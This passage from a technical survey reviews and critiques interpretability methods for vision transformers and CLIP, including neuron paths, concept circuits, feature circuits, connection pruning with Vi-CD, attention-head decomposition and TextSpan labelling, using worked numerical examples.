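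A layer with no selected neurons may still affect the decision. Its contribution may be spread across hundreds of neurons that each score low, or two neurons may be able to substitute for each other, which can lower both their scores. Scores can also be higher overall in one layer than in another, so that the top-ranked neurons all come from a single layer. Wang and colleagues argue that networks build abstract concepts gradually, so every layer should contain at least one important neuron. The residual stream weakens this argument because it carries information past each layer unchanged. A layer might add nothing important for a given photograph, and a method that must select a neuron from every layer would then return one with very little effect.

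A path contains one neuron from each layer, while a circuit can contain several per layer and often includes the connections between them. NeurFlow also selects neurons in every layer it covers, because it keeps 16 neurons from the previous layer for each neuron it has already chosen.

### Neuron Path and its joint score

Neuron Path, the method of Wang and colleagues, looks for the feed-forward neurons, one per layer, that together do most for the correct class. Let $\bar w_1, \dots, \bar w_N$ be the actual values of the neurons on the path, and let $F$ be the probability of the correct class. The joint attribution score raises all of these neurons together from zero to their actual values:

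$$\mathrm{JAS} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bar w_n \int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F(\alpha \bar w_1, \dots, \alpha \bar w_N)}{\partial w_l}\, d\alpha .$$

Ordinary integrated gradients multiplies each neuron's value by its own average gradient, and the products add up to the change in the output. The printed formula has a second sum inside the integral, so it multiplies the sum of all the values by the sum of all the average gradients. For $F = 3u + v$ with $u = 1$ and $v = 2$, the values add up to 3 and the gradients to 4, so the score is 12. Raising $u$ and $v$ from zero changes the output by 5. The extra 7 comes from two products that don't measure any effect in the network, $u$ times the gradient of $v$, which is 1, and $v$ times the gradient of $u$, which is 6.

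With one neuron there are no such cross terms, and the score equals the change in the output. They appear as soon as the path has a second neuron, and they can mislead the search. Suppose the first neuron has a value of 2 and a gradient of 1, the output is a weighted sum, and there are three candidates for the next layer:

| Candidate | Value | Gradient | Joint score | What it adds to the output |
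|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 6 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0 | (2 + 4) × (1 + 0) = 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | (2 + 0) × (1 + 2) = 6 | 0 |

All three tie, although B has no influence on the output and C is off.

### The search and its cost

ViT-B-16 has about $10^{42}$ possible paths, so Neuron Path searches greedily:

1. Score every neuron in the first layer on its own and keep the best.
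2. Score every neuron in the second layer jointly with the one already chosen, and again keep the best.
3. Continue in the same way up to the last layer.

The search never revisits a choice. If a neuron in layer 2 and another in layer 5 duplicate each other, raising the first alone changes nothing, because the second stays on. The search therefore has no basis for selecting the first and may never measure the pair's combined effect, which is the kind of effect a joint score is supposed to catch.

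Each score averages gradients at 20 points. Scoring each neuron separately in a model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons would take 737,280 forward and backward passes per image, while switching off each neuron in turn would take 36,864 runs. ViT-L-32, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, would need nearly two million passes per image to score each neuron separately. Wang and colleagues calculate the integrated gradients in parallel and estimate that each experiment takes 10 to 20 hours on A40 graphics processors. If an experiment covers all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, that is about one image per second, so the neurons in a layer presumably share passes.

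### Removing and doubling the path

To test the paths, Wang and colleagues set the chosen neurons to zero, or doubled them, and measured the change in ImageNet accuracy. They used three ordinary vision transformers and MAE-B-16, which has the same architecture as ViT-B-16 but first learned to fill in missing patches of images. One baseline picks the neuron with the largest activation in each layer. The other, Influence Pattern, comes from earlier work on the language model BERT. It multiplies together the derivatives of each chosen neuron with respect to the one before it, averaged as the image fades in, and picks the neurons that make this product large. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

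| Model | Zeroed: largest activation | Zeroed: Influence Pattern | Zeroed: Neuron Path | Doubled: largest activation | Doubled: Influence Pattern | Doubled: Neuron Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 | −0.33 | +0.46 | +2.04 |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 | −0.45 | +0.83 | +3.06 |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 | −0.86 | +1.12 | +5.02 |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 | −1.00 | +4.15 | +7.28 |

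Neuron Path had the largest effect in every case. In ViT-B-16 it changes only 12 of 36,864 neurons, so a loss of 2.4 points is large per neuron. Still, the model classifies nearly all images as well as before without its "most influential" path.

The comparison favours Neuron Path because its score uses the correct label of every image. The method selects neurons that raise the probability of the correct class, so doubling their activations should raise accuracy. The baselines lack this advantage, since large activations are not necessarily related to the class, and the formula printed for Influence Pattern stops at the neuron chosen in the last layer and does not include the class score. A fairer baseline would select the neuron in each layer with the highest individual integrated gradient for the correct class. It would also test the method's main claim, that scoring neurons jointly improves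 on scoring them one by one. The comparison also lacks a baseline of random neurons, although the largest-activation baseline has so little effect in the three ordinary models that it almost serves as one.

The joint score can't be a change in probability, since it averages 1.0086 for ViT-L-32 and a probability can't change by more than 1. MAE-B-16 has the lowest average of the four models, 0.0095, yet it lost by far the most accuracy when its path was zeroed. The score can rank candidates within a model with some success, but its size doesn't indicate how much a path matters.

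The word "path" also suggests that each neuron affects the next, which the tests don't show. A path can score well even if the neuron chosen in layer 3 has no effect on the one chosen in layer 4, because two neurons that add to the class score independently would score equally well. Images of one class tend to have overlapping paths, and the paths gave some guidance for pruning on held-out images, but neither result shows that the neurons form a chain. Switching off one neuron on the path and checking whether the next one changes would test this.

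### Circuits that start from active neurons

Granular Concept Circuits, the method of Kwon and colleagues, does test each link in this way. It starts from root neurons, whose activation on the photograph ranks in the top 1% across all images, and works forward. To find out what a neuron $c$ connects to, it sets $c$ to zero and measures how much each neuron $i$ in the next layer falls:

$$S_i = \frac{\max(0,\; a_i - a_i^{c=0})}{\sum_j \max(0,\; a_j - a_j^{c=0})}.$$

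If four neurons fall by 3, 1, 0 and −2, their scores are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. The last neuron rises when $c$ is switched off, so $c$ was suppressing it, and the method discards such connections. A statistical rule for extreme values then selects the unusually high scores. A neuron with such a score must also share more of its most strongly activating images with $c$ than the average pair of neurons shares. Each neuron that meets both requirements becomes a new starting point, and the search stops when no further neuron qualifies.

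One photograph can have many roots and therefore many circuits. A photograph of a scoreboard gave 17 circuits in ResNet-50, which Kwon and colleagues interpreted as sky, flags, a clock and other things, and one of a window screen gave 11. The search does not use the class score, so some of these circuits may represent what is in the photograph without affecting the decision. Kwon and colleagues see leaving out the class score as an advantage because it lets them find features that several classes share, such as the wheels of tanks and minibuses.

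To find out which circuits matter for a decision, one still has to switch them off. One experiment tested circuits in the last block of ResNet-50 on a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, that the network had labelled "soccer ball". Zeroing a circuit that responded to soccer balls raised the "schipperke" score the most, and so did doubling one that responded to black objects. This is a single photograph, but the procedure gives a concrete account of the mistake, and anyone could repeat it on other photographs.

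In the ResNet-50 test described earlier, switching off all the circuits of an image cut the class score far more than switching off random neurons. The results for other convolutional networks vary a good deal:

| Neurons switched off | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| circuits | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
| random | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| outside the circuits | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

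On MobileNetV3, a small network for phones, switching off the circuits lowered the average score by 4.4, compared with 2.3 for random neurons. For transformers, Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy instead, because normalisation can hide a change in the scores. Switching off the circuits lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 58.5% on a ViT, from 62.2% to 23.8% on CLIP, and from 81.9% to 36.9% on Swin, a transformer that attends within small windows of the image. Switching off random neurons lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

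Part of this gap arises because the method picks roots that are among the most active neurons on the photograph, while a random neuron may already be close to zero, so zeroing it does almost nothing. Random draws from the strongly active neurons would be a better control. Switching a circuit off also shows only that the circuit is necessary, and showing that it is sufficient would require keeping it and replacing everything else.

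Kwon and colleagues also removed single connections from the last block of ResNet-50, starting with the strongest, and performance fell steadily. A gradient-based method that Rajaram and colleagues published in 2024 did slightly better on this test, as expected, because it builds one circuit per set of example images and directly targets the class decision.

### Replacing neurons with learned features

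Neurons that respond to several unrelated things make any circuit hard to read. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, therefore build circuits from learned features. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after each layer. This is a small network that rewrites a vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a weighted sum of many fixed directions, under the restriction that only the $k$ largest weights may differ from zero:

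$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}.$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is one feature. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 outsiders found features easier to interpret than the stream's original coordinates in every layer. Kim and colleagues accepted autoencoders whose reconstructions missed up to 15% of the variance, and they keep the missing part as an extra "error" node that can enter a circuit. When it does, as in one of their published examples, the circuit has a part that nobody has interpreted.

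The search starts at the last layer and picks the $k$ features that do most for the class score. For a feature $u$ in the layer below and a feature $d$ already chosen, the importance of the connection is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u'),$$

where $m$ is the class score minus the average score of all classes and $u'$ is the median value of $u$ over the dataset. This estimates how much of $u$'s effect on the class score passes through $d$. The search adds up these values over all the chosen features, keeps the $k$ highest totals, and moves down another layer. A feature thus enters the circuit because it drives features already in it, a requirement that Neuron Path lacks. Adding up the features over all image patches first cuts the computation by a factor of about 200, to a few seconds per image.

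Kim and colleagues test whether the circuit is enough by keeping it and setting all other features to their medians. If the full model's score is 10, the score with everything at its median is 2 and the circuit alone gives 8.8, the faithfulness is (8.8 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 85%. They averaged this over circuits of different sizes, counting anything above 100% as 100%, on 1,500 ImageNet photographs:

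| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| features, ranked by their total effect | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| features, ranked by their effect on chosen features | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| the same, with corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| stream coordinates instead of features, otherwise the same | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

The correction in the fourth row removes or rescales parts of the backward pass that make a transformer's gradients noisy. It contributed more than the new ranking rule in all three models, so gradient quality seems to be the main limit on this kind of search. Features outperform coordinates partly because an autoencoder describes each patch with a few active features, so a limited number of features can hold much of the patch's information, whereas every coordinate of the stream is always active.

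The high percentages are also averages over many circuit sizes, while the circuits that Kim and colleagues describe in words have only three features per layer. In their example of a Granny Smith apple, green features come first, followed by round shapes in layer 6, round fruits in layer 8 and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. The example is easy to follow, but the 94.1% for the ViT doesn't measure how much of the decision those few features account for.

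Their second measure, which removes the circuit and keeps everything else, hardly separates good circuits from bad ones. The feature circuits scored over 99%, but random circuits scored 78% to 90%.

Kim and colleagues gave a better reason to trust the circuits by using them to reduce the model's reliance on misleading cues. In the ViT's circuit for a photograph of a freight car, the "freight car" feature depended on features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti is common on freight cars but doesn't make something a freight car. For each of seven classes, they used one photograph to find a misleading feature like this and switched it off. They then measured how well the class score separated photographs of the real object from photographs with only the misleading cue. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separation rose from 0.854 to 0.904, close to the 0.917 of a method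 that analyses all the training images of a class. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.1 points.

However, this method doesn't locate parts of the original network. A feature is a direction in the residual stream, and the circuit leaves out the attention heads and feed-forward neurons that write it there. Someone who wants to prune a head because of the graffiti would still have to find out which one.

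### Choosing connections

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, return to the original parts but select the connections between them. Vi-CD, their method, treats each attention head and each feed-forward step as a node. Every node adds its output to the residual stream, so a later node's input is a sum of contributions, and one can change a single contribution without changing the others. A head might matter only to the feed-forward step in layer 6, for example, and a score for the whole head wouldn't show this.

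Vi-CD keeps the search manageable by having all the heads in a layer share one input node. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads then has 2,041 possible connections, compared with 11,611 if each head had its own input node. However, Vi-CD can't cut a connection to one head without cutting it for every head in that layer.

Each photograph has a counterpart in which software has removed the object and filled in the gap. If $r_u(x)$ is what node $u$ contributes on the photograph and $r_u(\tilde x)$ what it contributes on the counterpart, node $v$ receives

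$$\sum_u \big[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde x) \,\big],$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 for connections in the circuit and 0 for the others. Vi-CD starts with every connection in the circuit and tries removing them one at a time. If the score of the class hardly drops, the connection stays out and the search goes on with the reduced circuit.

Vi-CD runs each test on the already reduced circuit, so it keeps one of two duplicate connections. A gradient method that scores connections on the intact network could give both a score of zero and discard both. This may be one reason Vi-CD did so much better than the two gradient methods it was compared with. On a ViT-B, it kept nearly full accuracy with under 10% of the connections, roughly 200. The better gradient method, EAP-IG, needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy, and the other performed close to random removal. The results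 on CLIP followed the same pattern.

The circuit contains under 10% of the network's connections, but it depends on the others more than that figure suggests. The remaining connections still operate, carrying what the network computes from the counterpart image, which keeps its background intact. The figure means that few connections need to carry information about the object. Żukowska and colleagues intend this because it keeps background cues out of the circuit, but Vi-CD would therefore miss a network's reliance on greenery to recognise bees.

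Żukowska and colleagues also measured accuracy only on photographs of the circuit's own class, just as NeurFlow's bee neurons were tested only on bees. Such a test doesn't show whether the circuit can tell its class from others. As a partial check, they merged the circuits of two classes and found that the merged circuit could tell the two apart without further training.

The circuits depend on which photographs go into the search. For each class, Żukowska and colleagues ran the search 20 times, each time with a different sample of 128 photographs. Any two runs shared about 60% to 80% of all the connections that either run found. At 70%, two circuits of 200 connections share about 165. Connections that start from attention heads varied most. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that the network has several overlapping ways to do the same thing, which fits with the search keeping only one of two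 duplicates. Another 2026 method, Certified Circuits, is meant to guarantee that small changes in the dataset leave a circuit's neurons unchanged.

The strongest evidence that the connections matter comes from typographic attacks, in which a word written on a photograph makes CLIP name the word instead of the object. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for 13 words that worked well as attacks. At the nodes where these circuits' connections start, they subtracted the direction in which activations shift when the text is present:

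| Text on the photograph | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy on clean photographs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| one large word | 39.1%, 2.8% | 57.0%, 55.8% |
| many small words | 39.4%, 1.6% | 57.1%, 55.7% |
| words along the border | 39.5%, 3.1% | 57.1%, 49.9% |

They set the strength of the intervention to reduce attack success by about 90%, and at that strength the model lost little accuracy except for words along the border. The same intervention on connections outside the circuit stopped the attacks only once the model itself began to fail. In a second experiment, with captions that contained words for weapons, the circuits were less distinctive. Intervening on the "assault rifle" circuit cut the rate of wrongly retrieved captions from 11.7% to 5.2%, but intervening on random connections also cut it to 9.1%, about 40% as large a reduction.

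### The four methods side by side

| Method | Unit | Search | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron Path | feed-forward neuron | forward, one per layer | 12 or 24 neurons per image | accuracy 2.4 to 26.5 points lower without them |
| Granular Concept Circuits | neuron, with links | forward from very active neurons | 11 and 17 circuits for two example images | average accuracy of three transformers falls from 73.6% to 39.7% without them |
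| residual replacement model | learned feature | backward from the class score, $k$ per layer | 3 features per layer in the worked examples | 82% to 94% of the class score kept, averaged over sizes |
| Vi-CD | connection | removes one at a time | under 10% of about 2,000 connections | nearly full accuracy on the circuit's class |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods because their tests differ. The first two methods remove the chosen parts, while the other two keep them and replace the rest. A network can still work without a circuit that would be enough on its own if other parts duplicate it, and it can fail without a part that is useless by itself. The first two methods also use zero as the replacement value, while the third uses medians and the last uses values from a photograph without its object.

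For explaining a single decision, Kim and colleagues' backward search best combines speed and evidence, if features are acceptable in place of the network's own parts. Vi-CD is better for finding the network's own parts behind a class. It has to test each connection at least once, but the resulting circuit applies to the whole class.

### Whether sparse weights give smaller circuits

A network with fewer weights might have smaller circuits that are easier to read. Gao and colleagues trained small language models with most weights fixed at zero and found circuits with about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models of equal quality. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether pruning a trained vision transformer also produces smaller circuits. The main model is DeiT-III, which has the same layout as ViT-B/16. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights and trained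 the rest further to recover accuracy. The model stayed within a few points of its original accuracy with 70% of its weights removed, but lost about twenty points with 90% removed.

Pruning made the weights more modular, meaning they split more cleanly into groups with strong connections within them and weak ones between them. Zhang measured how much better the feed-forward weights split than a shuffled copy. This gap rose from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and to 1.03 at 90%.

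To see whether decisions became simpler too, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes, or circuit, for each class that reproduces the model's decisions on whether images belong to that class. The 74,160 candidate nodes include feed-forward neurons, parts of attention heads and the outputs of several steps in each layer. Zhang used gradient descent to learn an on-off switch for each node, with a penalty for every node left on. Nodes that are off take their average values. The test uses 50 images of the class and 50 of other classes, so a circuit that gives every image the same answer would fail.

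Three precautions make the circuits of different models comparable:

- The target is the model's own answer, not the true label. Otherwise the search would reward a circuit for correcting the model's mistakes.
- Normalisation may not amplify the remaining nodes to make up for those switched off. Without this limit the pruned models' circuits looked smaller than they were.
- All circuits for a class are trimmed until they match their models equally well, since a circuit can always shrink by becoming less accurate.

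With these in place, a class circuit in the unpruned model contained 15.0% of the nodes, or about 11,000. In models pruned with Wanda, a method that removes weights with little effect on a layer's output, the circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. In a separate comparison, further training without pruning enlarged the circuits by 0.24 points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. The pruned circuits contained 3 to 9 times fewer weights, but only because the whole model had fewer, and they held at least the same share of the remaining weights.

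The circuits didn't become more separate either. In the unpruned model, 2.66% of all nodes belonged to at least 90% of the class circuits, about 14 times the share expected by chance. Relative to the size of the circuits, this shared core hardly changed at 70% sparsity and was about 11% larger at 90%. So a network whose weights fall into neat groups doesn't necessarily use separate groups for separate classes.

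This conclusion depends on the circuits not being artefacts of the search, so Zhang tested them in a model pruned to 70% with no further training. Restoring the weights removed from a class's circuit reversed most of that class's loss, much more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere, including in other classes' circuits.

The evidence that circuits got no smaller is stronger than the evidence that they grew. An increase of 0.57 points is about 420 nodes in 11,000, and it depends partly on the replacement value. In a test on 20 classes, when Zhang used activations from other images instead of averages, the circuits of one model pruned to 90% no longer differed clearly in size from the original's. The result is also compatible with that of Gao and colleagues. Their models had to learn every task with few weights from the start, whereas a pruned model has already learned to spread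 its decisions over many nodes, and pruning removes weights without removing any nodes.

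## Measuring what each attention head adds to the output

Circuit searches take many runs because they test parts by changing the network. In a vision transformer, one ordinary forward pass is enough to calculate every attention head's direct contribution, because the final class token is the sum of everything the layers have added to it. Gandelsman and colleagues write CLIP's image representation as

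$$M(I) = P\,\mathbf{z}^0_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l,h} \mathbf{c}^{l,h} + \sum_l P\,\mathbf{m}^l_{\text{cls}}, \qquad \mathbf{c}^{l,h} = \sum_i P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W^{l,h}\, \bar{\mathbf{z}}_i^{\,l-1}.$$

Here $\mathbf{z}^0_{\text{cls}}$ is the class token's starting value, $\mathbf{m}^l_{\text{cls}}$ is what the feed-forward step in layer $l$ adds to the class token, and $\mathbf{c}^{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$. The head weights the normalised vectors $\bar{\mathbf{z}}_i$ at all positions $i$ by the attention weights $\alpha_i$. The final projection matrix $P$ maps the class token into CLIP's shared image-text space. This map is linear, so projecting each term and adding the results gives the same answer as projecting the total.

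The output of ViT-L-14, a CLIP encoder with 24 layers of 16 heads, is the sum of 384 head terms, 24 feed-forward terms and one initial term. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) uses this sum to look for demographic bias in all 384 heads. Adding up the head terms while keeping the positions separate gives the contribution of each image patch, which can be shown as a heat map.

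Many versions of CLIP normalise the class token $\mathbf{x}$ just before the projection:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x}) = \gamma\,\frac{\mathbf{x} - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta.$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ depend on the entries of $\mathbf{x}$, so this step doesn't split into separate terms. Gandelsman and colleagues record both values during the forward pass and treat them as constants. They then multiply the factor $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$ into $P$ and divide the remainder, $\beta - \gamma\mu/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$, equally among the attention terms. The sum is still exact for the photograph being analyzed. But removing a head would change $\sigma$ and rescale all the other terms, so a head's contribution can differ slightly from the effect of removing it, even if no later layer uses its output.

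To get from vectors to a decision, let $\mathbf{t}_A$ and $\mathbf{t}_B$ be the encoded phrases for two classes, scaled to the same length. The margin of A over B is proportional to the dot product of $M(I)$ with $\mathbf{t}_A - \mathbf{t}_B$, so each head's share of it is the dot product of $\mathbf{c}^{l,h}$ with that difference. Here is an invented example:

| Term | Addition to the margin of A over B |
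|---|---|
| head 1 | 1.2 |
| head 2 | −0.3 |
| head 3 | 0.1 |
| the three heads together | 1.0 |
| everything else | −0.4 |
| margin | 0.6 |

The three heads move the margin by 1.0 towards A. Deleting head 1's term would leave a margin of −0.6, and the model would answer B. The same arithmetic works for an ordinary classifier if two rows of its final layer replace the encoded phrases. As with mean ablation, subtracting a head's average contribution leaves only what it adds because of this photograph.

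### Which layers contribute directly

In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues measured which terms of the sum matter by replacing them with their averages over ImageNet's validation photographs. They changed only the final sum, so the later layers still received the real outputs of the earlier ones. These are the accuracies of three CLIP models, in percent:

| Terms replaced | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
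|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.22 | 75.25 | 77.95 |
| all feed-forward terms | 67.04 | 74.12 | 76.30 |
| what heads read from the class token itself | 69.37 | 74.38 | 76.89 |
| both | 67.32 | 73.87 | 76.29 |

Nearly all the useful direct contributions therefore come from what attention heads read from image patches. Most heads' direct contributions aren't needed either, since replacing the terms of every attention layer except the last four hardly changed accuracy. Replacing those of the last four as well reduced it drastically. In ViT-L-14 the last four layers have 64 heads, few enough for people to examine one by one.

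### Labelling a head with text

A head's contribution is in the same space as CLIP's encoded texts, so one can look for phrases that describe it. TextSpan, the labelling algorithm of Gandelsman and colleagues, does this in four steps:

1. Run many photographs through the model and record the head's contribution to each.
2. Encode a large pool of descriptions, and drop the part of each encoded description that lies outside the space of the head's outputs.
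3. Take the dot product of each description with each recorded contribution, and pick the description whose products vary most from photograph to photograph.
4. Subtract the chosen direction from all the contributions and all the descriptions, then go back to step 3.

The algorithm looks for variation because a description that fits every photograph equally well can't explain how the head distinguishes between them. The subtraction in step 4 prevents near-repeats. Suppose an invented head's contributions to four photographs are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and there are three descriptions:

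| Description | Direction | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | 9 | already chosen |
| "orange" | (0.9, 0.4) | 7.45 | 0.16 |
| "round" | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The first step picks "red" and the second picks "round". Without the subtraction, the second step would pick "orange", which adds almost nothing new.

Gandelsman and colleagues applied TextSpan to the 64 late heads of ViT-L, using 3,498 descriptions written by ChatGPT. To check that the chosen descriptions captured what the heads do, they kept only the part of each head's contribution that 60 descriptions could express and replaced all other terms of the sum with averages. Accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model.

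This evidence is weaker than it looks because each head computes its 768-number contributions from only 64 numbers. The contributions therefore vary in about 64 directions, and almost any 60 different directions would preserve most of that variation. The results for shorter lists, which started at 10 descriptions, are more informative. The ChatGPT descriptions preserved more accuracy than common English words or random directions at every length.

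Many of the lists have an obvious theme. These are some of the first descriptions for four heads, with layers numbered from 0 to 23:

| Head | Theme | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| layer 23, head 10 | counting | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "An image of the number 3" |
| layer 21, head 11 | places | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada" |
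| layer 22, head 8 | letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |
| layer 21, head 3 | none apparent | "Precise timekeeping mechanism", "An image of Andorra", "thrilling sports challenge" |

People named the themes after reading the lists, and one theme can cover different things. The counting head's list mixes numbers of people with written numbers, so the head may react to a football shirt with a 10 on it much as it does to ten players. Gandelsman and colleagues also looked at the photographs that best matched a head's top descriptions, and these showed what was described. They suggest that a head may lack a theme because it has no coherent role, because the pool has no description of its role, or because the role appears only when several heads are taken together.

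Others have since tried to make the labelling depend less on human judgement. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024), ChatGPT labels the heads of several CLIP models using worked examples. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) adds a score for how well a head's descriptions fit its label. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) derives a head's concepts from its weights, without photographs, so the result can't depend on which ones someone picked.

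### Models without a text encoder

Most vision transformers have no text encoder, and some have a more complicated residual stream. Swin, for example, which uses windowed attention, merges neighbouring patches between stages and averages the final positions instead of using a class token. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) deals with the two problems separately.

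Their first algorithm, RepDecompose, finds the terms of the sum automatically. It starts from the final representation and works backwards through the operations that the software recorded during the forward pass. It applies each linear operation, such as merging or averaging, to every incoming term separately, and stops at non-linear ones. If the last step averages 49 positions, a head's contribution is the average of what it added at those positions. Like Gandelsman and colleagues, RepDecompose treats the measured mean and spread used in normalisation as constants.

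The second algorithm, CompAlign, translates the terms into CLIP's space. It learns one linear map $f_i$ for each component, by minimising the average over many photographs of

$$1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{c}_i),\; \mathbf{z}_{\text{CLIP}}\Big) + \lambda \sum_i \big\lVert f_i^{\top} f_i - I \big\rVert_F .$$

The first part is small when the translated terms add up to a vector that points in the same direction as CLIP's representation $\mathbf{z}_{\text{CLIP}}$ of the photograph. The last part penalises maps that stretch some directions more than others. Without it, a component that varies by 3 with shape and by 1 with texture could vary by 1 with shape and by 3 with texture after translation, and TextSpan would label it a texture component.

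DeiT, a vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, can be used to check the translation because its final layer has a vector for each of the 1,000 classes. Balasubramanian and colleagues used TextSpan to choose the ten class names that best described each component, once in DeiT's own space and once after translation. On average, 18.5% of the names matched, compared with 15.5% without the penalty and 8% with a single map shared by all components. Random lists would match about 1% of the time, so the translation preserves some of a component's role. But most names changed, although some only to a similar class, so a translated label is at best a rough guide.

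The last few layers matter more in some models than in others. When Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the contributions of one layer after another with averages, starting from the last, accuracy soon fell to zero in CLIP and DINOv2. In models trained on ImageNet, including DeiT, Swin and DINO (which learns without labels), accuracy declined gradually and reached zero only after they replaced more than half of the layers. They conclude that these models hold the same useful features in many layers. In Swin and in MaxViT, which mixes attention with convolutions, individual components also responded only weakly to any one feature.

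For this reason they score every component for every feature instead of giving each component one label. A feature such as location is a list of example words ("beach", "forest", "desert" and so on), which define a set $B$ of directions in CLIP's space. The score of component $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{\mathbf{b} \in B} \operatorname{corr}\Big(\big\langle f_i(\mathbf{c}_i), \mathbf{b}\big\rangle,\; \big\langle \textstyle\sum_j f_j(\mathbf{c}_j), \mathbf{b}\big\rangle\Big),$$

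where each correlation is taken over photographs. A component scores high if its location signal rises and falls with that of the whole representation.

However, a correlation ignores the size of a head's additions. If one head's additions range from −1 to 1 and another's from −0.01 to 0.01, and both vary in step with the total, the two heads get the same score even though the second has practically no direct effect. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their rankings with a second set, which ranked components by how well each one's match to a phrase such as "forest" tracks CLIP's match to the same phrase. The rank correlations averaged 0.68 for DeiT and up to 0.85 for MaxViT. The second set also relies on correlations, so the comparison wouldn't reveal the problem.

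Some CLIP models use a ResNet, which ends in a layer of attention heads that pools the feature maps. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) splits the output of this layer into one term for each pair of a neuron $n$ and a head $h$:

$$\mathbf{r}^{n,h} = \sum_i a_i^h\, z_i^n\, \mathbf{w}_n^h,$$

where $z_i^n$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$, $a_i^h$ is the head's attention weight there, and $\mathbf{w}_n^h$ is the row of the head's matrix that belongs to the neuron. This gives direct contributions only for neurons that feed the pooling layer, since earlier ones act through non-linear functions.

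### Starting from a concept

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, work in the opposite direction, from a concept to the heads that express it. Their method is called SAMD, for Scalable Attention Module Discovery. It represents the concept as a vector $\mathbf{v}$ and scores each head by how closely its output $\mathbf{a}^{l,h}$ points in that direction, averaged over a set $D$ of examples:

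$$\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \cos\big(\mathbf{a}^{l,h}(x),\, \mathbf{v}\big).$$

The highest-scoring heads form the concept's module. Su and colleagues then multiply the outputs of these heads by a number $s$ and leave the rest of the model alone.

Most of their experiments concern language models, but they also tested ViT-B/32, a transformer trained to classify ImageNet. Each class is a concept, and $\mathbf{v}$ is the row of the final layer that computes the class's score. They used 200 training photographs per class and selected three of the 144 heads. For "tabby cat", all three were in the last layers. As they lowered $s$ from 1 towards −1, accuracy on the chosen class fell quickly to 0%, while overall accuracy fell only a little on average. Overall accuracy fell more when they targeted certain classes, and they suspect that the model was also becoming less able to recognise similar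 classes.

A negative $s$ reverses the three heads' contribution instead of just removing it, so complete failure on a class doesn't prove that the class depends on them. If the heads add 1.2 to the margin, setting $s$ to 0 reduces the margin by 1.2, and setting it to −1 reduces it by 2.4, because the heads now subtract 1.2 instead of adding it. Accuracy at $s = 0$ is the fairer test of dependence. A comparison with three other heads from the same layers would also help, but the vision experiment doesn't include one. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't establish causes and that a module may contain too many heads or too few.

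Cosine similarity also ignores the size of a head's output. A head whose output has a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.3 with $\mathbf{v}$ adds 3 to the class score. A head with a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.9 adds 0.9, but SAMD ranks it higher. Ranking by the dot product would put the larger contribution first and take no more computation.

### Heads that act through other heads

A head can be essential to a decision and contribute nothing directly. Suppose a head in layer 3 detects wheels and writes what it finds to the image patches, not to the class token. A head in layer 11 reads this from the patches and adds 1.5 to the margin for "sports car":

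| Term | Intact | Early head switched off |
|---|---|---|
| early head | 0 | 0 |
| late head | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| everything else | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| margin | 1.0 | −0.3 |

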